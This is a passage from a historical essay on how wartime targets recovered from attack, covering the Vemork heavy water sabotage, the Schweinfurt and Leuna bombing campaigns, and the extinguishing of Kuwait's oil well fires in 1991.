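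About 140 American bombers attacked on 16 November 1943, and he turned out to be right on both counts. Sources usually put the number of Norwegian dead at a little over twenty. PBS reports that the heavy water plant was undamaged, and Waltham reports that the building around it suffered minimal damage. Hydro's history reports instead that both the power station and the electrolysis plant were totally destroyed. *Mission 11* (1943), a press report from the day after the raid, gives the power station as the announced target. Damage there could have stopped the heavy water cells even if no bomb hit them.

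The Norwegian government in exile protested. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* that the Norwegian ambassador visited him on 15 December with a copy of a complaint already delivered to the British. It concerned two bombings that had done great damage to "non-military establishments". The Norwegian government blamed poor cooperation between the Allied forces and the Norwegians, and asked for better cooperation. The memorandum does not name the places bombed, but the date makes it very likely that Rjukan was one of them. Hull thanked the ambassador and promised to raise the matter with the War Department.

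Yet the bombing ended heavy water production for the rest of the war, and the Germans decided to move the heavy water and the equipment to Germany. Reader and Clark (2013), in *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, credit the bombing with forcing the Germans out of Vemork. According to Waltham, it had this effect even though it missed its target because Vemork also supplied explosives production, which the Germans feared more raids would endanger.

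The commandos destroyed the heavy water cells without killing anyone, which stopped production for three to six months. Production stopped until the end of the war after the bombing, even though the bombers missed the cells and killed civilians. The outcomes differed because of what each attack led the Germans to expect. After the commando raid, they could post more guards and hope to keep the next team out. They had no similar defence against 140 bombers, and heavy water was worth less to them than the rest of the factory. If it had been the most valuable thing at Vemork, they might have repaired the damage and stayed.

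### The ferry

Moving the heavy water exposed it to attack along the route. The barrels had to go down the valley by train and then along Lake Tinn on a passenger ferry, the *Hydro*. London ordered the resistance to stop the shipment. The local saboteurs knew that friends and neighbours would be on board, and asked whether the result would justify the reprisals. London replied the same day that it was "very important" to destroy the cargo.

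Knut Lier Hansen and his companions hid a time bomb in the bottom of the ferry, which sank in deep water on 20 February 1944. Fourteen local people drowned. The Germans took no further deliveries from Vemork. The saboteurs had met so little security that officials in London wondered whether the Germans had filled the barrels on board with ordinary water.

Six decades later, an underwater archaeology team raised barrel 26 from the lake bed with its seal intact. A laboratory at Imperial College London measured its contents at 1.1% heavy water, plus or minus 0.2, which matched the 1% on Norsk Hydro's shipping list. Since the list was right about that barrel, it is probably right about the others. According to the list, the cargo was mostly very dilute and contained the equivalent of about half a ton of pure heavy water. The barrels with the most concentrated heavy water were little more than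 half full, so some of them floated. The Germans probably recovered those and sent them on to Berlin.

### Would Germany have had a reactor, or a bomb?

The half ton of heavy water on the ferry was about a tenth of what the Germans thought one reactor needed, and according to PBS, making plutonium for a weapon would have taken ten or more reactors. Some popular accounts make claims for the sabotage that don't fit what is known about the German programme. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months of delay may have prevented a German victory, and the NZ Herald reported that the ferry's cargo was enough to put Germany "well on the way" to becoming a nuclear power.

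The historian Mark Walker dates the decisive choice to early 1942. Scientists in Germany and the United States were then telling their governments that nuclear weapons were possible but would take a couple of years. American officials expected a long war and went ahead. German officials thought they had to win quickly or lose, so they saw no use in a weapon that was two years away. The German army returned the research to civilian control. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved little beyond some construction work.

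All this happened months before the gliders left Scotland, so sabotage cannot have caused it. The programme also did not grow much afterwards. Waltham counts at most 70 scientists, only 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor. The Nuclear Museum attributes the failure mainly to poor coordination and weak support. Physics World, reviewing a book on the raids, calls their effect "rather limited".

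The scientists also wasted some of the heavy water they had. An accident at Leipzig in June 1942 destroyed an experiment containing 140 kilograms of heavy water, more than a month's output from Vemork. Two rival groups ran separate experiments. One, under Kurt Diebner, showed in 1943 that uranium cubes hung in heavy water worked better than the flat plates Heisenberg preferred. Heisenberg's colleagues in Berlin still kept using plates until late 1944.

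There is a better case that the sabotage kept Germany from building a working reactor. In early 1945 Heisenberg's team, having moved to a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, finally used the cubes, with one and a half tons of heavy water. The reaction did not sustain itself. Reed reports that the team estimated at the time that the assembly needed to be half as large again, which implies another three-quarters of a ton of heavy water. Germany had lost up to a ton in the commando raid and the sinking of the ferry, and more through the months of lost production.

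That comparison slightly overstates what the saboteurs achieved, because much of the ferry's cargo was too dilute to use without further processing, and the larger assembly would also have needed more uranium. In 2009 Italian engineers modelled the Haigerloch reactor with modern software and found a reproduction constant of about 0.85. This is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before, and it has to reach 1 for the reaction to keep going. They blamed the layout. Neutrons need about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down properly, and the uranium cubes were only 5 to 8 centimetres apart. But spacing the same cubes more widely would have taken a bigger tank and more heavy water, so the effects of bad design and shortage are hard to separate.

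With another ton, Germany might have had a small working reactor by late 1944 or early 1945, but it would still have been years from a bomb. The Germans had apparently done little work on how to separate plutonium from reactor fuel, and the Haigerloch reactor's only control was a lump of cadmium to throw in if the reaction ran away.

The Allies did not know this. The physicist Per Dahl, who wrote a history of heavy water, told PBS that they were "surprisingly uninformed" about German nuclear physics. Given their ignorance, the commando raid is easy to defend, since it risked only volunteers and came while the Germans were expanding the plant. Sinking the ferry is harder to defend in hindsight, because production had already ended and fourteen people died.

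### Stock, transport and a second source

When a product comes from one place, an attacker can target its stocks and transport as well as the factory. In 1940 the French kept a stock of heavy water out of German hands without hurting anyone. The commandos' most lasting damage was probably also to a stock, since the Germans rebuilt the cells but could not get back the 500 kilograms of heavy water. The saboteurs also attacked the transport, which turned out to be the weakest point. Two to three hundred German soldiers guarded Rjukan and Vemork in the winter of 1942–43, but a few men with a home-made bomb could walk onto the ferry.

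The attacks would not have worked for long against a buyer with a second supplier, and heavy water could be made elsewhere. In July 1942 the American government agreed to pay for a plant at Trail, in British Columbia, where a mining company already made hydrogen for fertiliser much as Norsk Hydro did. The plant cost 2.8 million dollars and began production about eighteen months later, in January 1944. By May it had produced enough heavy water, about six tons, to fill the world's first heavy water reactor, near Chicago.

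Harteck and Clusius made their proposal half a year before the Americans agreed to pay for Trail. If the German army had accepted it and built at the same speed, a plant in Germany could have been running by the summer of 1943, before the bombers reached Vemork. The Germans seriously pursued the idea only after they lost the Norwegian supply. Disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents then delayed the work, and the war ended before the Germans had a plant.

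## How fast did bombed German industries recover?

Germany gave up making heavy water in Norway after one large air raid, but at home it tried to repair nearly everything the Allies bombed. Ball-bearing production returned to its old level about a year after the first big raid, and German arms makers never ran seriously short of bearings in the meantime. But aviation fuel production fell by 97% between April and September 1944 and never came close to recovering. Germany gave each industry an emergency chief with priority for workers and materials, so a weaker repair effort can't explain the difference in recovery.

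The best evidence is in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The Survey's staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, questioned thousands of people and collected factory records. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, the air generals who proposed the Survey wanted the public to accept it as unbiased, but they also fended off a British offer to take part. The Survey still judged several of their raids with the heaviest losses ineffective. Those findings deserve more trust than its general praise of air power, because the generals would have preferred the opposite result.

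### Schweinfurt

A bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction by resting it on hardened steel balls or rollers. Aircraft engines, tanks and machine tools need bearings. American analysts singled out the German bearing industry as especially vulnerable and predicted that its loss would quickly affect every other industry. Germany had few bearing plants, and those around Schweinfurt, in northern Bavaria, made about half of the country's bearings.

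On 17 August 1943 about 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt while a second force attacked an aircraft factory at Regensburg. Escort fighters lacked the range to go all the way, and German fighters attacked both forces almost continuously. The Survey counts 36 bombers lost on the Schweinfurt raid, and the total for the day was 60. (One volume of the official history gives the losses of the two forces the other way round, but the next volume agrees with the Survey.)

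The bombs destroyed or damaged 663 machines at Kugelfischer, one of the two main works. Output from its ball-making department fell from 140 tons in July to 50 in September, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Survey found that Schweinfurt as a whole was making 35% of its pre-raid output that month, which means Germany had lost about a third of its total bearing production.

The bombers went back to Schweinfurt on 14 October. German defences shot down 60 of the 291 that took part, and another 17 returned too damaged to repair, according to the Air University History Office's *'Black Thursday'*. The Americans could not keep losing a fifth of the force on each raid, so they stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

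German bearing output fell by 40 to 50% in this period. The official history attributes most of the fall to the Germans' decision to move machines to safer places, which took the machines out of use for a time. The Survey found production back at its pre-raid level by the autumn of 1944, but Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who had run aircraft production, recalled an average of about 9 million bearings a month after the recovery, compared with 11 to 12 million before the raids. The Survey's figure is safer to rely on, because Milch was speaking from memory and gave no dates, and an average over many months would be lower than the final level.

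### Where the missing bearings came from

Stocks probably made up most of the shortfall in bearings. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in a July 1945 statement that bearings had once taken six to eight months to get from the factory to the user, and that his ministry cut this to 14 days. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a page on a military history website, reproduces the statement. If Speer was right, Germany had at least six months' worth of bearings in depots and goods wagons, and the faster deliveries released more than five months' worth of them, though this could only happen once.

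That reserve can be compared with a rough estimate of the loss. If national output stayed at half its normal level for three months and then climbed steadily back over the next ten, the loss would be 0.5 × (3 + 10/2), or four months of normal production. Speer's delivery times may be exaggerated, and an engine maker can't use bearings of the wrong size, but a reserve of about that size could have covered the whole loss. There were other stocks too. Milch, whose testimony is also on EUCMH, remembered a store near Magdeburg with enough bearings of every type to last several months.

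German engineers also found they needed fewer bearings. Speer put the savings at 50 to 60% in various kinds of equipment, and Milch thought aircraft makers could replace about 60% of theirs with something simpler. Most of the savings were in airframes, where he believed the bearing companies' salesmanship had created much of the demand. Engine makers depended on the stocks instead.

Imports from Sweden supplied roughly a tenth of Germany's bearings, and the Swedish company SKF also owned a large part of the industry inside Germany. The Allies pressed SKF to stop the deliveries, and in June 1944 the Otago Daily Times' *Swedish Ball-Bearings* (1944) reported that Sweden had agreed to reduce them very substantially. When a member of the British parliament asked that month whether deliveries had ended, the minister replied, "I did not say that" (Hansard). SKF committed to stopping completely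 only in October 1944, according to The Local's *'Swedish shipments to Nazis may have been ransom for captured Swedes'*. By then German production had recovered. The imports helped in the worst months, but they could not have made up for losing half of domestic output.

Repairs went quickly because bombs damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them, a pattern the Survey noticed after raids on many industries. A machine tool under a collapsed roof often needed little more than cleaning and a new shed. Speer's ministry also took over tools that German firms had already ordered for new bearing plants. It moved production to Lower Silesia and to scattered sites in Franconia, the region around Schweinfurt, so that a single raid could no longer stop half the industry.

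The Survey concluded that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production. That may be slightly too strong, because several captured commanders blamed defective bearings for the number of tanks that broke down. But nobody has produced evidence that German factories had to stop because they lacked bearings.

### Speer's case for more raids

Speer wrote that arms production would have stopped after about four months if the Allies had bombed all the bearing plants at the same time, repeated the attack three or four times at two-week intervals, and then hit every attempt at rebuilding with two heavy raids every eight weeks for half a year.

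The Americans could not have done this in 1943. At the October loss rate, they would have lost about 60% of their initial bomber force in four raids. The P-51 Mustang, the fighter that could escort the bombers all the way, arrived in December and was available in large numbers only in early 1944, when dispersal was already under way.

Four months is also hard to reconcile with Speer's claim that six to eight months' worth of bearings had been in the pipeline. He may still have been right about the danger, because a shortage of a few special types could have stopped engine production sooner. But he was a prisoner under interrogation, and he had some reason to describe his ministry's recovery as a narrow escape. A sustained campaign would probably have hurt Germany badly, but the Allies did not yet have the air force to carry one out.

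### Aircraft factories and the price of dispersal

By late February 1944 the Americans had the fighter escorts they needed to attack the German aircraft industry. They dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants in one week, and over the next few weeks they hit every plant they knew of. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September.

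A new body, the Fighter Staff, had taken over production. It brought idle machines into use, cut the number of aircraft types and split the work among many small sites. It may also have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise output. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who led the Survey's work on overall effects, later wrote in Outlook India that attacks on bearing and aircraft plants had been "sadly useless". That is fair about output, but during these raids the escorts killed many of Germany's experienced pilots, whom the extra aircraft could not replace.

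Dispersal made the aircraft industry harder to bomb but more dependent on railways, because parts that had once moved within a factory now had to travel across the country. By the end of 1944 a rail shipment could take six to eight weeks, and in March 1945 about 2,000 trains loaded with air force material stood idle around Germany. The captured German air generals agreed that the loss of transport and fuel, rather than the bombing of the factories, had finally crippled aircraft production.

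By 1944 Allied bombers could reach almost any part of Germany, so it could not move its factories to safety within the country as the Soviet Union had in 1941. The remaining option was to move them underground. Speer's ministry planned 3 million square metres of underground space and had finished half of it by February 1945, too late to make much difference.

### Ploiești

The Romanian refineries at Ploiești were Germany's largest source of oil products made from crude. On 1 August 1943 the Americans sent 177 bombers from North Africa to attack them at low level, and lost more than fifty. The bombs knocked out roughly two-fifths of the refining capacity, but deliveries to Germany kept rising until the following spring.

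Romania's refineries could process much more oil than its wells produced, and before the raid they had been using only about three-fifths of their capacity. The capacity that survived was therefore almost exactly what they needed. Managers started up idle units and sent the crude there. Unlike the demolition of 1916, the raid left the wells untouched and hit the refineries, which had spare capacity.

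The Americans returned in April 1944 with a larger force based in Italy and attacked repeatedly. Meanwhile, British aircraft laid mines in the Danube, which carried much of the oil to Germany. Together, the two campaigns sharply reduced deliveries, and in August the Red Army occupied the oil region. The Survey doesn't separate the effects of the bombs and the mines, so the 1944 figures can't show how long the refineries would have needed to recover.

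### The synthetic fuel campaign

Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal. Hydrogenation plants mixed ground coal or tar with hydrogen under very high pressure to produce a liquid, then turned it into petrol in further stages. *German Oil Production*, a record of Allied investigations after the war, describes these plants' share of aviation fuel as overwhelming. There were only 13 main synthetic fuel plants. Paul Schneider, who had directed German fuel production, told CIOS, an Allied intelligence committee, that just five sites had the units needed to make an important high-grade aviation blend.

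American bombers first attacked the synthetic fuel plants in force on 12 May 1944. Parramore's *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* quotes Speer's memoirs, in which he says he told Hitler that the enemy had struck "one of our weakest points". Speer's one hope was that the Allied air staff would be as "scatterbrained" as the German one and move on to something else. The bombers attacked again on 28 May, but the main campaign had to wait until after the Normandy landings in June.

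The Survey gives these monthly outputs for the synthetic plants, in tons:

| 1944 | All products | Aviation fuel |
|---|---|---|
| April | 310,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | no figure |
| July | no figure | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Production recovered a little in November and December but remained a small fraction of the April level. Major Frank Neubert, a German air force officer, recalled that production was lowest in October and November and partly recovered in early 1945. The Survey's dates are more reliable because it had the plants' own records, while Neubert had spent the period in Italy.

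The German air force needed 160,000 to 180,000 tons of fuel a month. From September it received 30,000. Most of that must have come from stocks, since the synthetic plants were making only 5,000. Training flights were cut first, so new pilots went into combat with less experience.

The raids also did damage that the planners had not foreseen. Two of the fuel plants produced 60% of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, an ingredient of both explosives and fertiliser. Monthly output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. The government diverted nitrogen from farming to munitions, and when that supply ran out, factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

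### Repair and attack at Leuna

The largest synthetic plant was at Leuna, near Leipzig, and its records show how the contest between bombers and repair crews went. The Survey's account gives these dates and shares of capacity:

| Raids | Production restarted | Output reached before the next raids |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | after about 10 days | partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% |
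| 20 July | 23 July | 35% |
| 28 July to 7 October (seven raids) | 14 October | 28% |

Six more heavy raids followed in November and December, most of them in bad weather and off target. The plant then ran at about 15% of capacity from January until nearly the end of the war.

The figures in the last column fall partly because the crews had less time for repairs. They had over a month to reach 75%, twelve days to reach 53% and a week to reach 35%. But repairs had also become slower. In the autumn the crews had about six weeks, interrupted by one small raid, and reached only 28%. Speer blamed the gas and water mains, which each attack weakened further, so that the same weight of bombs caused a longer stoppage.

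He also recalled that plants at first needed six to eight weeks to restart. Leuna was partly running after ten days, so he may have been thinking of something closer to full production.

Leuna averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to April 1945, losing about ten months of normal production in eleven months. This took the Allies 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage they dropped on Schweinfurt's bearing plants in the entire war. Most of the bombs missed, and at three large fuel plants that the Survey examined closely, perhaps 3% of the bombs hit anything worth damaging.

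Edmund Geilenberg, whom Hitler's government put in charge of repairing the fuel plants, used as many as 350,000 men, many of them forced labourers, to rebuild the plants, disperse production and dig underground sites. Speer estimated that between 1 and 1.5 million people were dealing with air-raid damage of all kinds, so roughly a quarter to a third of them were working on fuel.

### Why fuel collapsed and bearings did not

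Repeated bombing was probably the most important cause. A synthetic rubber plant at Hüls, in the Ruhr, was a large chemical works like Leuna, but the Americans bombed it heavily only once, in June 1943. It closed for a month, reached 72% of capacity after three months and returned to full production after seven, losing about three months of output in total. Leuna's crews could restart production within days, but they seldom had more than a few weeks before the next raid.

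Repeated raids alone did not prevent recovery, though. The Allies also bombed aircraft factories repeatedly in February and March 1944, and output rose. Fuel plants were harder to restart. Speer explained that a chemical works must restore at least one complete line, from the first stage to the last, before it can make anything, while a damaged engineering works can restart with whatever machine tools still function. For the same reason, Geilenberg could not scatter a hydrogenation plant among sheds and breweries as the Fighter Staff scattered aircraft production, so the large plants stayed at sites the Allies already knew.

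Stocks delayed the shortages of both fuel and bearings. From May 1944, Germany used more fuel than it produced, and within six months it had almost emptied its reserves. The stocks of bearings may not have been much larger in proportion, but they had to cover only a temporary fall in output. If the Allies had stopped bombing the fuel plants after two months, the reserves might have lasted until production recovered.

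Substitutes mattered even within the oil industry. Speer recalled that refineries using crude from Hungary and elsewhere could still make 60,000 tons each of motor fuel and diesel a month until the end of the war. These refineries could not do the work of the special units that turned ordinary petrol into aviation fuel. Civilian industry therefore had enough fuel for its lorries, but aircraft stayed on the ground for lack of aviation fuel.

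The two campaigns also took place at different stages of the war, which limits the comparison. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. Nobody knows how the bearing industry would have coped with the air force that attacked Leuna. It would probably have lost much more production, but it could have kept making some bearings in scattered workshops, and most users could have managed with fewer.

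### Bombs, railways and lost territory

German output figures from late 1944 no longer measure bomb damage alone, because so much else was going wrong at the same time. Parramore reports that some historians attribute the collapse of German fuel production to the Allied armies, which captured the sources of raw material. This explanation fits aviation fuel poorly. Its output had already fallen by more than 80% in July, a month before Germany lost Romania, and nearly all aviation fuel came from plants inside Germany. The explanation is stronger for motor fuel, because Romania and Hungary had provided about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943.

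The effect of lost transport is harder to separate out, because monthly production figures don't show whether a factory stopped for lack of coal or because of bomb damage. German industry ran on coal, and the railways carried most of it. In the spring and summer of 1944 the Ruhr was sending out 12,000 wagons of coal a day instead of the usual 22,000, and by early 1945 only 3,000 or 4,000. *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (Mierzejewski, 2017) argues that the arms economy collapsed because this link between coal and transport was cut in late 1944. Leuna used brown coal mined nearby, so lost transport probably explains less of its decline than it does for plants that relied on long rail journeys.

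Because labour was short, the men rebuilding Leuna in the summer of 1944 were unavailable to make shells or tanks, so some of the damage appears only in the figures for shells and tanks, if it appears anywhere. Air defence also diverted resources. Anti-aircraft guns made up about 30% of all the guns Germany produced in 1944, and Speer thought that many of them would have been excellent anti-tank weapons at the front. Harrison argues in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* that nobody can judge an economic attack without considering how the enemy adapted to it. On that view, the bearing raids harmed Germany more than the Survey's "no measurable effect" suggests, because the redesign, the moves and the extra guns all used up resources.

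It is also hard to know how much Germany would have produced without the bombing. Speer estimated that bombing had cut arms production by 30 to 40% in 1944, but he was comparing actual output with his ministry's targets, which it might have missed anyway. The Survey pointed out that total war production kept rising through the city raids of 1943, but admitted that this proved little. The armaments index actually made no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944, and it might have kept climbing without the raids.

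The Survey attributed Germany's resilience mainly to spare capacity, since most factories worked a single shift and had more machines than they needed. Richard Overy and other economic historians have since disputed its picture of a half-mobilised economy, arguing that Germany mobilised heavily from the start of the war but used its resources inefficiently. On either account, Germany had unused or poorly used capacity to draw on when the bombing began. A country whose factories were already running day and night would have recovered more slowly from the same raids.

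## Why were Kuwait's burning oil wells put out in months?

Iraqi troops blew up most of Kuwait's oil wells in February 1991. The war ended about two weeks later and nobody attacked the fields again, whereas the crews at Leuna had to repair their plant between air raids. Experts expected the fires to burn for one to five years, but crews put out the last one on 6 November 1991, eight months after the war. Oil output took about another year to return to its pre-war level, and the refineries took longer to recover.

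### What Iraq destroyed

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Senior managers of the Kuwaiti oil industry formed a crisis team in London and soon learned that Iraqi troops were placing explosives around the wellheads, the sets of valves that control a well at the surface. The troops set off the charges on 16 February 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires*. Iraq later blamed coalition bombing for the fires, but a panel of the UN Compensation Commission, which decided claims against Iraq, found that Iraqi explosives had caused most of them.

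The UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996) has the fullest count of the damage, using figures from the state-run Kuwait Oil Company. The company had 914 working wells before the war, and Iraqi explosive charges damaged 798 of them. Of these, 603 were on fire, 45 were gushing oil without burning, and 150 were not leaking.

Counts made in 1991 range from 697 to 749 damaged wells, partly because smoke and flooded roads kept surveyors away for almost two months. Some officials also confused damaged wells with burning ones. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *200 Kuwaiti Well Fires Killed; 532 Left to Go* (1991), Kuwait's ambassador to Washington put the number of fires at 732, which was the oil company's figure for all damaged wells. Most counts put the number of fires at 600 to 650.

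The troops also destroyed more than half of the country's 26 gathering centres, where oil from many wells comes together for processing. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Kuwaiti Oil Sector Damage Worse Than Feared* (1991) describes heavy damage to the smallest of the three refineries. The Iraqis had taken the control equipment and spare parts from the other two. Coalition bombers had destroyed the main export terminal's pipe junctions while trying to stop Iraq from pouring crude into the Gulf, but engineers thought they could repair the terminal within a month. Most of the inland pipelines survived.

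### The forecasts

Planners had expected much less damage. GulfLINK's *Fighting the Oil Well Fires*, a US Defense Department history, puts the experts' worst-case estimate before the demolition at 100 to 125 wells. Kuwait's national oil company had planned for 200 fires, which it thought would take two years and $2 billion to put out. After reports of more than 500 fires, Nadir Sultan, who ran the company's international arm, raised the cost estimate to $5 billion, still $10 million per well.

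Red Adair, the world's best-known oil-well firefighter, gave the longest forecast three months later. He told a US Senate panel that putting out the fires might take five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Red Adair Says Halting Oil Fires May Take 5 Years, Blames Kuwait*. Joe Bowden, who ran the rival firm Wild Well Control, had been more hopeful in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Kuwaiti Well Control Campaign Progressing* (1991).

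| 1991 | Forecaster | Fires out | Oil output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nadir Sultan and other Kuwaiti officials | 3–4 years | full capacity in perhaps 4 years |
| March | Ahmed Murad, Kuwait Oil Company | more than a year for the worst | full exports in 5 years |
| May | Joe Bowden | over 90% within a year of starting | 250,000–500,000 barrels a day by the end of 1991 |
| June | Red Adair | up to 5 years | no forecast |
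| July | Kuwait's ambassador | almost all by March 1992 | no forecast |
| Result | | 6 November 1991 | pre-war rate around December 1992 |

The early forecasters had little experience to go on, since the previous record for simultaneous fires in one field was five, in Libya in 1965. In January, Bowden told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that a single well could take two days or three months. Murad expected that about a quarter of the fires would need relief wells. A relief well is a second hole, drilled at an angle to meet the original well deep underground so that crews can plug the original from below. Drilling one is slow, and Murad thought each would cost $3 million to $6 million. By May, Bowden had not met a blowout that needed a relief well.

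Adair knew as much about well fires as Bowden did, but his five-year estimate was largely a complaint about supplies. He told the senators that his men were idle for lack of equipment, water and medical support. Crews had capped 157 wells in the three months since the first teams arrived, and at that pace they would have finished in the spring of 1992. Adair must have expected the work to slow sharply, because those had been the easy wells. In October he wrote to the senators that crews had received what they needed soon after his testimony.

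### Killing a well

Before firefighters could approach a well, other workers had to clear the site of mines and unexploded bombs, including cluster bombs that coalition aircraft had dropped. Lorries brought earth for an access road. Workers dug a lagoon nearby, lined it with plastic sheeting and filled it with a million gallons of water.

The firefighters sprayed this water to protect themselves and their machines from the heat, and to cool the ground around the well. Then they dragged away the wreckage. At some wells, half-burned oil and sand had formed a very hard crust several metres high, which crews had to break up with heavy machinery before they could control the fire.

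Crews put out many of the fires with a steady curtain of water alone. At other wells, they detonated explosives hung over the well, which used up the oxygen and put out the flame. A Hungarian team mounted jet engines from a MiG-21 fighter on a tank and blew fires out with water and air. Some crews placed a steel pipe 30 to 40 feet high over the well to lift the flame off the ground, then pumped in water or liquid nitrogen.

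Oil kept gushing after the flame was out, so the crew still had to close the well. They cut off the broken wellhead to reach sound pipe. Where the pressure was fairly low, they pushed in a tapered tube called a stinger and used it to pump in drilling fluid mixed with rope fibre and pieces of rubber inner tube. The fibre and rubber sealed the gaps, and the crew could then pump in enough fluid to stop the flow. Wells with higher pressure needed a new set of valves weighing up to 23 tonnes, which only a large crane could lift into place. Crews sometimes capped a well while it was still burning.

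### Why the work sped up

Crews controlled about one well a day in March. According to GulfLINK, the rate rose to three a day in May and eight in October. The Kuwait Oil Company gave a similar October figure in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Kuwaiti Well Fire Battle Expected to End Soon* (1991), but Santa Fe International, the Kuwaiti-owned drilling company overseeing the work, put it at four. By GulfLINK's count, about 184 wells remained on 10 October, and crews finished them in 27 days, or nearly seven a day.

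Most of the increase in the capping rate came from extra teams. At first, military debris in the fields limited work to eight teams at a time, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Mideast Well Fire, Oil Spill Plans Taking Shape*. There were 12 teams by July and 27 by September. In both spring and autumn, each team capped roughly one well every three or four days. Experience and better tools probably helped too, because the autumn teams kept up this pace on larger wells. One new tool, a jet of water and abrasive grit, cut through a damaged wellhead in hours instead of days.

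By the end of August, teams from China, Iran, France, Hungary, Britain and the Soviet Union were at work. The established companies had doubted that newcomers could help. "I never heard of a Chinese or an Iranian firefighting team," a vice president of Adair's company said in the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait to Hire More Firms to Fight Oil Fires*. A local team, the Kuwait Wild Well Killers, started in September and put out 41 fires, according to the trade magazine MEED.

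A shortage of water slowed the work in the spring, when Bowden said the strongest wells would have to wait for it. Engineers solved the problem by reversing the flow in more than 90 miles of oil pipeline to bring sea water from the Gulf to the lagoons. They could do this because the demolition had left most of the inland pipelines intact.

Heavy machinery also arrived slowly. By May, more than 30 flights by the US Air Force's largest transport planes had brought in over 2,000 tons of supplies. The crews eventually used more than 5,000 pieces of heavy equipment. Adair blamed the delays on bargain-hunting by the engineering companies that bought the supplies. Santa Fe's chairman replied that bids for identical equipment had ranged from $25.5 million to $96 million. Both were probably right, since competitive bidding took time but the Compensation Commission later cited it in accepting Kuwait's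 costs as reasonable.

### Restoring production

In late October 1991, with the last fires almost out, Kuwait was producing 290,000 barrels a day, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. That was only 16% of the average for 1989, the last full year before the invasion. Annual figures in the Energy Information Administration's *International Petroleum Statistics Report* (1994) show how output recovered:

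| Year | Thousand barrels a day | Share of 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1,783 | 100% |
| 1990 | 1,175 | 66% |
| 1991 | 190 | 11% |
| 1992 | 1,029 | 58% |
| 1993 | 1,872 | 105% |

The recovery time depends on what counts as the pre-war level. The UN Compensation Commission's *Rapport et recommandations du Comité de commissaires concernant la quatrième tranche* (2000) records the national oil company as saying that it returned to its pre-war rate in December 1992, 22 months after the demolition. The company based its claim on 1.5 million barrels a day, Kuwait's quota in the oil exporters' cartel OPEC. Monthly output first passed the higher 1989 average in February 1993 but did not stay above it until July. Murad's figure of five years was more than twice the actual recovery time on any of these measures.

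Between the end of the war and the end of 1992, Kuwait lost oil output equal to about fourteen months of production at the 1989 rate, assuming it produced almost nothing in the first two months of 1991. Nearly half of that loss came after the last fire was put out.

Capping a well did not always put it back into use. The oil minister expected to abandon about a tenth of the damaged wells. Of the rest, about 40% needed only minor work, and engineers had yet to assess the others. The company planned to drill 26 new wells by the end of 1991 and another 80 in the first half of 1992. But Bowden had said in May that about 50 of the capped wells could be producing within a day, so a shortage of usable wells was probably not the only problem. The company blamed damage to its surface facilities for keeping output at or below 1.9 million barrels a day until July 1993.

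Kuwait's wells recovered before its refineries. Modern rigs could drill replacement wells quickly, while the refineries had lost the control equipment they needed to run. Gas processing returned to normal in mid-1993, and the company claimed lost refining profits up to June 1994, although the last six months of that claim were a forecast. In Romania in 1917, a large refinery had restarted long before the wells.

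### The cost and the lost oil

Kuwait claimed $951 million for controlling the wells, including $293 million for construction equipment but only $207 million for the international firefighting and support contractors. After auditors checked the invoices, the Compensation Commission's panel awarded $610 million. It moved most of the remainder to other claims because the equipment had also been used in the later rebuilding. GulfLINK gives a higher figure of $1.5 billion for firefighting, and more than $5 billion for restoring the whole oil industry. MEED's figure of $11.5 billion for the fires alone is hard to reconcile with any of these.

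Lost sales cost much more than the firefighting. The Commission awarded about $14.75 billion for them, an amount that also covered the seven months of occupation. Iraq was still paying it off three decades later, according to The New Arab's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq*.

The oil company also claimed that 1,255.5 million barrels had burned or spilled. The panel accepted 912.2 million. It rejected the estimate for most of Greater Burgan, the largest field, because the company's consultant had assumed that the pressure at the bottom of each well was no higher than at the surface. This is physically impossible and made the oil appear to flow out too fast. The panel's engineers modelled the most productive wells one by one, allowing for damaged wellheads and the hard crust that had narrowed some of the openings. They estimated that this part of the field had lost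 597.2 million barrels, compared with the company's estimate of 940.5 million.

The accepted total equals about seventeen months of production at the 1989 rate, but only 1% of Kuwait's reserves. Murad had feared losing 10 to 15%, and had warned that water and sand entering the reservoirs could raise production costs by 400%. Kuwait's 1993 output makes crippling damage unlikely, but it came partly from new wells, and it doesn't measure how much oil Kuwait will eventually recover. Iraq argued before the Commission that Kuwait's reserves were so large that it would not feel the loss for decades.

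### What an occupier would have lacked

Kuwait's oil managers began preparing while Iraq still occupied their country. From London they negotiated with firefighting companies and hired Bechtel, an American engineering company, to manage the recovery. They had planned for fewer fires than there were, but the first teams arrived on 11 March, less than two weeks after the fighting stopped.

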